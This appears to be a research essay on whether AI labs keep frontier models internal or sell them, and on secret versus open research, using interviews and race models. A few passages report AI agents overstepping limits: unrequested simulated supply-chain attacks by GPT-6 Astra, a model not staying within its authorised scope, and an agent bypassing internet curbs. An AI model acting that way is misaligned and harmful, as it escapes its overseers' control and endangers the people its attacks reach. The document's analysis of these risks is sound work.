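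Outsiders can't check most of this evidence because Anthropic removed from the public report the majority of what METR had found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the details were commercially sensitive and could give others a roadmap for going faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). If he is right about the roadmap, Anthropic also gains by keeping secret how it uses Claude in research.

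Even a true doubling wouldn't mean Anthropic should stop selling its best models. METR compared Anthropic with its own past, while *f* in the formula compares it with rivals that also have strong models. If OpenAI's researchers are 1.8 times as fast as they used to be and Anthropic's are twice as fast, *f* is only about 1.1.

### What AI researchers expected

In *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) asked researchers whether labs with a model that could significantly speed up AI research would release it or keep it internal, and whether they would use it to make money or to do more research. They invited 182 people and interviewed 25 in August and September 2025, for 40 to 60 minutes each. Seven interviewees worked at leading AI companies, four had done so before, nine were academics, and the rest came from other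 companies and nonprofits.

Of the 20 who gave a clear answer, half expected labs to keep such models internal and a fifth expected public release. The others thought it would depend on the company or the government. The paper's abstract gives a higher figure, with 17 of the 25 expecting advanced models to be "increasingly reserved for internal use" at companies or governments. The 17 may include people who expected labs to sell weaker versions and keep the strongest for themselves.

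| Argument | Favours | Interviews that raised it |
|---|---|---|
| Releasing the model would speed up competitors | keeping it internal | 12 |
| Limited computing power is worth more in research | keeping it internal | 10 |
| Others could copy or misuse the model | keeping it internal | 6 |
| Labs need revenue and investors' money | release | 10 |
| The government might step in | release | 7 |
| A company's business model or culture favours openness | release | 6 |
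| Customers can find valuable uses that the lab can't | release | 4 |
| The capability will spread anyway | release | 3 |

One researcher who had left a leading company suggested that $100,000 of computing might do AI research worth $1 million in salaries. If so, each dollar of computing would produce $10 of value in research, compared with about $2.90 from OpenAI's paying users in 2025. But a saving on salaries isn't the same as income, and the first $100,000 spent on computing for research is likely to do more good than the thousandth $100,000.

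The counts show which arguments came to interviewees' minds, not how strong those arguments are. The sample wasn't random, and only 14% of those invited took part. One author identified the arguments in the transcripts, and Claude sorted the interviewees' overall positions, so another reader might have counted differently. The interviews took place before the most relevant cases of 2026.

In the study, a doctoral student predicted that labs would train a large model, keep it private because selling it would be uneconomical and invite distillation, and sell cheaper models distilled from it. This has partly come true. OpenAI later sold cheaper models based on GPT-6 Astra, but it also sold Astra itself.

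### Four models held back in 2026

A lab that releases a model may have to pay for what customers do with it. If there is a 1% chance that a release will cost the lab $50 billion, the expected loss is $500 million, which is the value of a month's lead in the earlier example. Keeping the model in-house avoids that loss, but the lab still faces risks from using it internally. Anthropic had about 30,000 AI agents doing research and engineering at any one time in August 2026, according to Mint. Its monitoring system blocked about one in 47,000 of their actions, or more than 20,000 that month.

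Labs usually give safety as the reason for withholding a model, but commercial motives could often lead to the same decision.

| Case | Reason or purpose the lab gave | Commercial motive for the same decision |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic restricts access to Claude Mythos Preview | its ability to help with cyberattacks | saving chips, or keeping a strong research tool from rivals |
| OpenAI limits GPT-6 Astra's cyber features | its ability to help with cyberattacks | avoiding liability, or charging selected customers more |
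| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | it didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope | avoiding liability and complaints about a faulty product |
| OpenAI publishes mathematics papers by an unreleased model | sharing progress in mathematics | publicity without letting rivals use the model |

The motives for restricting access are hardest to separate for Mythos. METR found that it could handle software tasks that take a skilled person at least sixteen hours. The same skill helps attackers break into computer systems and labs build their next models. A company might limit access because it was worried about attackers, was short of chips or wanted to stay ahead, so the restriction alone is weak evidence of which concern mattered most.

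With Astra, OpenAI restricted only the capability it said was dangerous. *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (Axios, 2026) reports that on 1 September OpenAI named Astra its first model to reach the "Critical" cyber level in its safety rules, and said that only a small group of testers would get its full cyber capabilities. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests but does other work. If OpenAI had mainly wanted to save chips or slow its rivals, it would have limited general programming and research too, but rivals could buy those abilities within days.

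Government tests also support the stated reason. Before Astra's release, the UK's AI Security Institute tested it with OpenAI's cyber filters switched off. In 29.2% of simulated runs, the model carried out an unrequested supply-chain attack (one that reaches its victims through software they rely on). GPT-5.6 Sol, the previous model the institute tested, did so in 6.3%, according to The Next Web (2026) in *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests*. The danger is real even if OpenAI might also earn more by selling the full features to approved customers.

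OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. Reuters (2026), in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, says the company dropped the plan because the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope. Safety and profit both favoured holding the model back, since few businesses want to pay for a model that does things they haven't permitted. The delay also cost OpenAI fairly little, because it could keep selling the original Astra and released Astra 6.2 in November.

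OpenAI probably wasn't holding back GPT-6.1 to use in its own research. In late September, it said it would pause training, evaluation and tool use with its most capable models, according to *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (Press Trust of India, 2026). A company that wanted a private research advantage would have kept using such models.

The mathematics papers are different because OpenAI made the model's results public. On 6 October it published 722 manuscripts that the model had written, many with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. OpenAI warned that the results without Lean proofs could contain errors, according to *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (The Next Web, 2026). Sharing progress in mathematics explains why OpenAI published the papers, but not why it withheld the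 model.

The arrangement suits OpenAI well commercially. Mathematicians and investors can see what the model produces, but competitors can't put their own questions to it or use it in their research. OpenAI may have held the model back for other reasons, though, such as it being unfinished, unsafe or too expensive to run for millions of people. Rivals do learn from the papers that such results are possible, which is part of what they would have learned from a release.

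### Why labs still need to sell

The feedback loop needs chips, and labs pay for many of them with money from customers and investors. At the upper estimate of GPT-5's gross profit, holding it back for six months would have cost OpenAI $3 billion, more than a third of its 2025 spending on computing for research. A lab that keeps its best model private might have a better research assistant but fewer chips to run it on.

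Investors could make up the difference for a while. *How the AI Labs Make Profit (Maybe, Eventually)* guesses that OpenAI or Anthropic could raise perhaps $250 billion to $500 billion in one more large funding round, but probably not $1 trillion. Anthropic's listing gave it another source of money, but shareholders will expect enough revenue to cover its commitments for chips and servers.

A start-up founder told Field and colleagues that secret models are less likely than people think, because "holding a model back is expensive". He thought labs had to show investors growing revenue to keep raising money. Private results can impress investors too, as OpenAI's mathematics papers might, but they don't show that customers will pay.

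The pressure to release models varies between companies. Some researchers whom Field and colleagues interviewed thought a lab inside a larger technology company could more easily keep a model internal. Google can fund research from advertising, for example, while Anthropic depends on selling access to Claude.

A lab can earn revenue from a cheaper or weaker version while keeping its best model for research, but this works only while the version on sale is competitive. If a rival releases something better, customers have a reason to leave, and the lab has to decide whether keeping its best model private is worth the risk of losing them.

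## Competition with secret research compared with competition under open publication

The leading labs now compete mostly through secret research. If they all published their methods promptly, they would probably have shorter leads and waste less effort repeating each other's work. It is harder to say whether they would invest as much or take more care over safety. No group of leading labs has published everything promptly since AI models became valuable products, so much of the comparison relies on theoretical models.

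### Leads in ideas and leads in months

A lab's lead over a rival can be measured in ideas or in time. Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI progress, confused the two in a 2019 essay. He argued that if AI progress became fast enough, a company with a lead of a few months to three years might gain enough power to take over the world, which he called a "decisive strategic advantage" (DSA). He corrected the mistake in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*.

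Suppose the leader knows 60 ideas that its rival doesn't, and each lab learns 10 new ideas a month. The rival needs six months to learn 60 ideas, so the leader is six months ahead. How faster research changes this lead depends on where the new ideas come from.

| What changes | Leader's ideas per month | Rival's ideas per month | Gap in ideas | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 | 10 | 60 | 6 months |
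| Public work speeds up both labs at once | 20 | 20 | 60 | 3 months |
| Secret work speeds up only the leader, for a year | 20 | 10 | 180 | 18 months |
| Each lab finds the same secret method, the rival six months later | 20 | 20 | 120 | 6 months |

If public work speeds up both labs, the leader stays 60 ideas ahead, but the rival can learn 60 ideas in three months. If only the leader speeds up, the gap grows by 10 ideas a month. After a year the gap is 180 ideas, which would take the rival 18 months to learn.

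The last row shows the case where every lab keeps its ideas secret. The leader doubles its pace with a secret discovery, and the rival makes the same discovery when it reaches that point six months later. The gap in ideas has doubled by then, but so has the rival's pace, so the rival remains six months behind. Kokotajlo compares the labs to identical cars that accelerate onto a motorway three seconds apart and stay three seconds apart even as the distance between them grows.

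He thinks a mixture is more realistic and considers a leader that gets 90% of its new ideas from public work. Suppose the leader learns 18 public ideas a month and finds two of its own, while the rival learns the same 18 and finds one. After a year, the leader's advantage has grown from 60 ideas to 72, but its lead in time has fallen from six months to about 3.8 months.

Nobody has measured how much of today's progress comes from public work. The share has presumably fallen as labs have stopped publishing, which would help leaders keep their leads.

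A shorter lead doesn't always reduce profit. If capability jumps come twice as often and each keeps the leader ahead for half as long, the leader is ahead for the same share of the year. But it has to pay for twice as many jumps, so its profit rises only if public research lowers the cost of each one.

### A race in which every lab shares the danger

Labs may also choose a different pace if they can't get ahead of one another. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models labs that compete for a commercial prize while sharing the risk of a catastrophe. The model covers a "takeoff period", which begins when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field.

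Each lab divides its computing power between serving customers, safety research and capability research. Safety research gets a fixed 5%, and the lab chooses how to split the rest between the other two. More capability research brings the lab to the end of the takeoff period sooner, and getting there before its rivals improves its chance of winning the prize. Three equally advanced labs each have a one in three chance. A lab that is a year ahead of two equally advanced rivals has a 55% chance.

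Going faster is also more dangerous, because safety researchers have had less time to learn before each new level of capability. A catastrophe at any lab destroys what every lab hoped to earn, but each lab considers only its own loss. In a race between *N* labs, a lab will accept one more month of delay only if

*V* ≥ *N* × *r* + *κ* × (*N* − 1) × *π*

*V* is how much the extra month reduces the cumulative hazard, which is the sum of the monthly rates of risk over the takeoff period. A cumulative hazard of about 1.39 means a 75% chance of catastrophe. *r* is the monthly discount rate, which measures how much a lab minds waiting for its money. *κ* measures how much a head start improves a lab's odds of winning, and *π* is the prize's share of everything the labs stand to earn.

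Gan uses three labs (*N* = 3), with *r* at 0.25%, *κ* at 0.075 and *π* at one half. Waiting then contributes 0.0075 to the right-hand side and the prize contributes 0.075, so a lab slows down only if a month of delay cuts the cumulative hazard by about 0.083. If the chance of catastrophe starts at 75%, a cut of that size lowers it by about two percentage points. *N* multiplies *r* because each lab counts only a third of the danger that its own speed adds.

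If a common rule sets the same research share for every lab, no lab can win the prize by speeding up, and whoever sets the rule can take all the danger into account. Delay is then worthwhile whenever *V* is at least *r*, which is 0.0025.

Under ideal open publication, every lab publishes its capability findings immediately, so all labs work from the same frontier. One lab's extra research advances its rivals as much as itself, so it cannot get ahead. With three labs, extra research by one brings everyone's arrival forward by a third as much as if all three had done it, and adds a third as much danger. Because the benefit and the danger shrink equally, the lab stops at the point the common rule sets.

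| Case | Computing used for capability research | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs race in secret | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Research is secret, but speed doesn't affect who wins the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Ideal open publication | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The figures for the secret race are assumptions. The 18 months and the 75% chance of catastrophe come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan assumed that racing labs put half of their computing into research, then chose *κ* so that the model produces that share. If the race carries a 25% chance of catastrophe instead, the common rule lowers it to 3.8%, and the model's formula gives a takeoff period of about 48 months.

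The result also requires safety research to progress during a delay. If researchers learned nothing in the extra months, slowing down would only expose people to dangerous models for longer, so the racing labs would not slow down and a common rule would not require them to.

### How real labs differ from the model

A research share of 0.06% means that labs almost stop trying to improve their AI models. The takeoff period still becomes only about four times as long, because the model assumes that each lab's computing power doubles every six months whatever the lab does, growing nearly 2,900-fold over 69 months. Real labs buy chips with money from customers and investors, who pay partly for a lead. If publication removed the leads, labs would probably buy fewer chips.

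The model also leaves out what labs earn from customers along the way. In a growing market, labs would have a reason to improve their AI models even if every rival improved equally. That would probably keep research well above 0.06% and the takeoff period well below 69 months.

Gan says real publication falls short of the ideal because it comes late, labs keep some of their research private, and foreign rivals can read it too. When labs publish late, some of the race returns. Under the model's contest formula, a lab that stayed six months ahead of two evenly matched rivals would have a 44% chance of winning the prize instead of 33%. DeepMind embargoes strategic papers for six months, though these are only some of its research.

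The model doesn't explain why labs would publish. If two labs publish everything, the third can use their findings and keep its own secret, which brings back the head start that publication was supposed to remove. An agreement to publish would therefore need checks, like an agreement to slow down.

One lab acting alone achieves much less, whether it slows down or publishes. If a single lab cuts its research to 0.06%, its two rivals cut theirs only from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 57%. Gan doesn't calculate the effect of one lab publishing alone, but that lab would presumably do worse than one that only slowed down, because it would also help its rivals. The White House accord doesn't limit speed or require publication, so in the model the race stays as fast as before.

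### Whether labs would spend less on research

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* examined the case for and against openness in 2017, when leading developers still published much of their work. Bostrom uses "openness" to mean releasing code and publishing methods as soon as practical. He distinguishes a general rule that makes every developer more open from one developer's decision to be more open than its rivals.

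A general rule could reduce investment because a lab would keep less of what its research earns. It would still keep some, because copying takes time and a lab with many customers can profit from an idea that everyone knows. Bostrom adds that a lab could profit from knowing about a discovery before anyone else, even if it published soon afterwards, for example by buying shares in companies that were about to benefit.

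Despite that loss, publication would spare labs from repeating one another's work. Suppose three labs each find 10 ideas a month, of which four are the same at all three. If they keep their research secret, each lab learns only its own 10 ideas. If they all publish, each learns 22: the four they all found, plus six more from each lab. If they also stop duplicating work, each learns 30. In that case, the labs would have to cut their research by more than two-thirds before any of them learned less than it had in secret.

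The real threshold is lower, since a lab can't use everything it reads. The closest evidence on how much companies cut back comes from a study of American manufacturers by Arora and colleagues. In that study, a 10% increase in rivals' use of a company's research was associated with 1.4% fewer papers from the company. That response is small, but the leading AI labs compete more closely than most of those companies do, and sudden full publication would be a much larger change.

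In Gan's model, open publication cuts the research share by more than 99%, far beyond any plausible threshold. Gan counts that fall as the benefit of publication because it gives safety research time to catch up. Someone who thinks a catastrophe is very unlikely would count it as a drawback, since people would wait years longer for better models.

The model also treats three labs that share their findings as moving no faster than one lab with average effort. If labs kept their research budgets the same, sharing would probably speed them up. Publication therefore slows AI development only if the drop in investment outweighs the gain from sharing.

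Bostrom found no general answer about the effects of a rule requiring all developers to publish their research. He thought people might be better off even if the rule slowed research slightly, because free software and published methods would spread existing capabilities more quickly and cheaply. A large slowdown would probably outweigh that benefit.

He thought a single altruistic lab that chose to publish would plausibly speed up progress, especially if it worked on theory or on better ways of building models. But he cited a 2003 model by the economist Gilles Saint-Paul in which free innovations can drive out so much commercial research that growth falls. A lab would have less reason to fund a project if it expected an equivalent to appear for free.

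### Why scientists share and labs don't

Academic scientists also race one another, yet they usually publish. The philosopher Michael Strevens offered one explanation in 2017. If sharing speeds up every group in the same proportion, each group keeps its chance of winning, and the discovery comes sooner.

Suppose a leading lab succeeds twice a year on average and its rival once a year. The leader will want to share research if sharing helps it more than it helps the rival.

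| | Leader's success rate | Rival's success rate | Leader's chance of being first | Average wait for the first success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No sharing | 2 a year | 1 a year | 67% | 4 months |
| Sharing helps both in proportion | 4 a year | 2 a year | 67% | 2 months |
| Sharing brings the rival level | 3 a year | 3 a year | 50% | 2 months |

A leading AI lab often knows more than it could learn from a challenger, so the last row of the table matters to it. Sharing research still halves the wait, but it also lowers the leader's chance of winning.

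The philosopher Remco Heesen studied research projects in which a group can publish after each of several stages. Publishing earns credit for that stage but helps rivals with the next. Suppose two equally able groups are working on two equally difficult stages, worth 100 units of credit in total, and one group has just finished the first. If it publishes, it gets the credit for that stage and has an even chance of finishing the second stage first. If it keeps its result secret, it has an even chance of finishing the second stage before its rival finishes the first, which would earn it all 100 units, but it risks losing the credit for the first stage.

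These payoffs assume that the rival publishes each stage as soon as it finishes.

| Value of the two stages | Payoff from publishing the first stage | Payoff from keeping quiet |
|---|---|---|
| 50 and 50 | 75 | 62.5 |
| 5 and 95 | 52.5 | 73.75 |

Scientists earn credit for each paper, so their position is more like the 50–50 split. An AI lab earns most of its money when it sells the finished model. Its researchers may want credit for every step, but the company has good reason to keep the work secret until the product is ready.

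Sharing safety research usually harms a lab's competitive position less than sharing capabilities research does, because it is less likely to change which lab makes the next capability jump. This fits Anthropic's practice of publishing safety work while withholding findings on capabilities. But some safety methods also make models more useful, and a lab may want to keep those secret.

### Close races and crowded races

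Bostrom's main worry about openness was that it could make the race closer just as AI became dangerous. A developer might then lose if it used any safety method that took time or made its model less capable. He thought it was more clearly beneficial for a lab to publish its safety techniques and goals than its code and scientific results.

A lab with a six-month lead can spend two months on tests and still have four months alone on the market. If public research cuts its lead to three months, the same tests leave it only one month. The reported cuts in OpenAI's testing time since GPT-4 fit Bostrom's argument about close races, but they don't show what publication would do, because OpenAI kept the later models' methods secret too.

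A longer lead gives a lab time for tests, but the lab might prefer to use that time to get further ahead. In Gan's contest formula, a comfortable lead only slightly reduces the incentive to rush. An extra month of head start adds about 1.9 percentage points to a lab's chance of winning the prize when two labs are level, and 1.5 points when the lab is already a year ahead.

Gan and Bostrom reach different conclusions partly because they consider different kinds of publication. If every finding reached every lab immediately, skipping safety work wouldn't put anyone ahead. If labs published enough to stay close together but kept some findings private, each could still hope to win, and none would have much time to spare. Late or partial publication might therefore lead to less safety work than either complete secrecy or complete openness.

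Publication could also bring more labs into the race. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety as they race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds humans at a wide range of mental work. In the model, when the same total resources are spread across more firms, the industry spends more of them on speed and less on safety, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to cause a disaster.

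Once enough firms are competing, they keep racing even though each expects AGI to leave it worse off. According to UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the economists work, Dziuda explained that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it joined the race, so it may as well try to win.

For example, suppose a lab is deciding whether to join three others in a race. It would lose 100 in a catastrophe whether or not it joins. The chance of a catastrophe is 19% if it stays out and 20% if it joins. If there is no catastrophe, joining also gives it a one in four chance of a prize worth 40. Its expected loss is 19 if it stays out and 12 if it joins, so it joins, even though it would prefer that no lab raced.

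Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues study the number of firms, and their model doesn't include openness. Their result counts against publication only if publication increases the number of serious competitors. Publication would help labs that have computing power but lack the methods, but a start-up without computing power still couldn't train a leading model. Prompt publication would also reduce the value of being first, which drives the race in their model.

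The number of labs matters in Gan's secret race too. Two labs would put 11% of their computing into capability research, three would put in 50%, and four would put in 95%, the most the model allows. Under ideal publication, labs stop at the same amount however many there are. So new entrants are dangerous mainly if publication is good enough to let them in but too slow to remove the prize for being first.

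### Releasing weights while keeping other things private

Several companies mix open and closed models. OpenAI keeps its flagship models closed but released the gpt-oss models with open weights in August 2025. Alibaba lets anyone download its Qwen models and charges customers to run them on its cloud service. DeepSeek publishes weights and many of its methods, and sells API access.

*The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) explains how such a mixture can be profitable. In the paper's economic model, a developer sells a foundation model to a company that builds an application with it, and another developer offers a competing foundation model in a second period. Openness covers anything that makes the original foundation model easier to adapt, including weights, documentation and tools.

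More openness leads the customer to use the model more at first, but it also makes switching cheaper later, because the customer can reuse some of the published tools with the new model. Experience with the original model works in the other direction. The customer stays if

*k* × *Q* ≥ *η*

where *η* is openness, *Q* is how much the customer used the model in the first period, and *k* is how much that experience lowers the cost of continuing with it.

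The developer can charge a high fee of 2.5 or a low fee of 0.5. The results below follow from the paper's formulas and one set of its illustrative values.

| Value of experience (*k*) | Developer's first fee | Openness, as a share of the maximum | What the customer does later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | high | 100% | switches |
| 0.20 | high | 22% | stays |
| 0.26 | low | 94% | stays |

When experience matters little, the developer can't keep the customer cheaply, so it opens its model completely and charges as much as it can before the rival arrives. When experience matters more, it restricts openness to make switching harder. When experience matters a great deal, a low fee gets the customer to use the model so much that the customer will stay even if the model is fairly open. So a very open developer may have given up on keeping its customers, or may be confident they will stay.

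Xu and colleagues also show that a law requiring full openness can reduce the combined benefit to the companies and users. With *k* at 0.26, the developer cannot keep the customer under such a law, so it raises its first fee from 0.5 to 2.5. Use falls by 42% in the first period and rises by only about 4% in the second, and the combined benefit falls by about 3%. With the other values in this example unchanged, the law does harm only when *k* is between about 0.257 and 0.267. Elsewhere it makes no difference or helps. If experience with one model is also useful with another, the problem can disappear.

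The model assumes that rival AI models are about equally capable, so it can't show whether openness discourages the research behind the next jump. It does suggest that an openness rule's effect on prices depends on how hard it is for customers to switch.

Jamison and Yu (2026), in *Competing for the Future of AI*, studied the benefits of openness using data on 95 open models from Meta, Mistral, DeepSeek, Alibaba and OpenAI. They scored each model's openness and counted how many developers built on it each month between July 2023 and October 2025. They estimate that the immediate benefits of openness were less than half its immediate costs, and conclude that companies expected to benefit later, when outsiders' work helped them build better models.

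That conclusion is tentative. Jamison and Yu chose values for the cost of openness that made their model reproduce the companies' choices, rather than observing that cost. Their evidence that outside developers improve later models is also thin, because it comes from 62 pairs of successive models at only five companies. A company that attracts many developers may produce better models for other reasons, such as having more money.

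Among weaker models, greater openness was associated with more developers, but the association weakened as quality rose. Jamison and Yu estimate that it turned negative for models scoring above about 0.43 on a quality scale from 0 to 1, on which the median model scored 0.17. They suggest that the best models need too much computing power for most developers to run themselves, which makes downloadable weights less useful.

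Meta's recent change fits this pattern. In 2024 it explained its open Llama models by saying that "selling access to AI models isn't our business model", and it made Llama weights widely available through 2025. In April 2026 it introduced Muse Spark through its own apps and an API, without downloadable weights. A company that hopes to sell API access to a strong model has more to lose by giving the model away. But the timing alone doesn't establish Meta's motive, and other concerns, such as misuse, could explain the same choice.

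DeepSeek released R1 openly even though the model was close to the frontier, so a company with a strong model doesn't have to stop releasing weights.

Open weights put pressure on prices because customers can run the model without paying its developer, but rivals learn less from them than they would from a published method. We therefore can't use companies' choices about weights to predict what would happen under open publication.

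### The two kinds of competition compared

The comparison below assumes that the leading labs either keep most of their methods secret or all publish them promptly.

| | Secret research | Open publication | What this rests on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of leads | stay the same in months, or grow if secret work speeds up only the leader | shrink as public work speeds everyone up | models |
| Investment in research | higher at each lab | probably lower, by an unknown amount | models, and evidence from American manufacturers |
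| Prices | stay high until a rival catches up | fall sooner | evidence that prices fall once models are equal; the effect of publication is an inference |
| Entry | new labs need both methods and computing power | new labs mainly need computing power | case studies of GPT-3 and similar models |
| Duplicated work | more | less | reasoning, because nobody has measured it |
| Time for safety testing | a long lead leaves time for tests, but a prize for speed discourages them | complete publication removes the reason to rush; partial publication may leave less time | models that disagree |
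| Outside scrutiny | outsiders can test the product but not check how the lab made it | outsiders can check the method and repeat the work | evidence from R1, whose paper went through peer review and whose approach other labs repeated |

The years before ChatGPT are the closest AI has come to a real trial of open publication. Bostrom wrote in 2017 that researchers at Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu regularly presented their latest work at conferences, sometimes with the code. Those companies still paid for research, so prompt publication didn't remove their reasons to invest. But they earned most of their money elsewhere, so we can't infer from their openness how much a lab would invest if it depended on selling models and had to publish the methods behind them.
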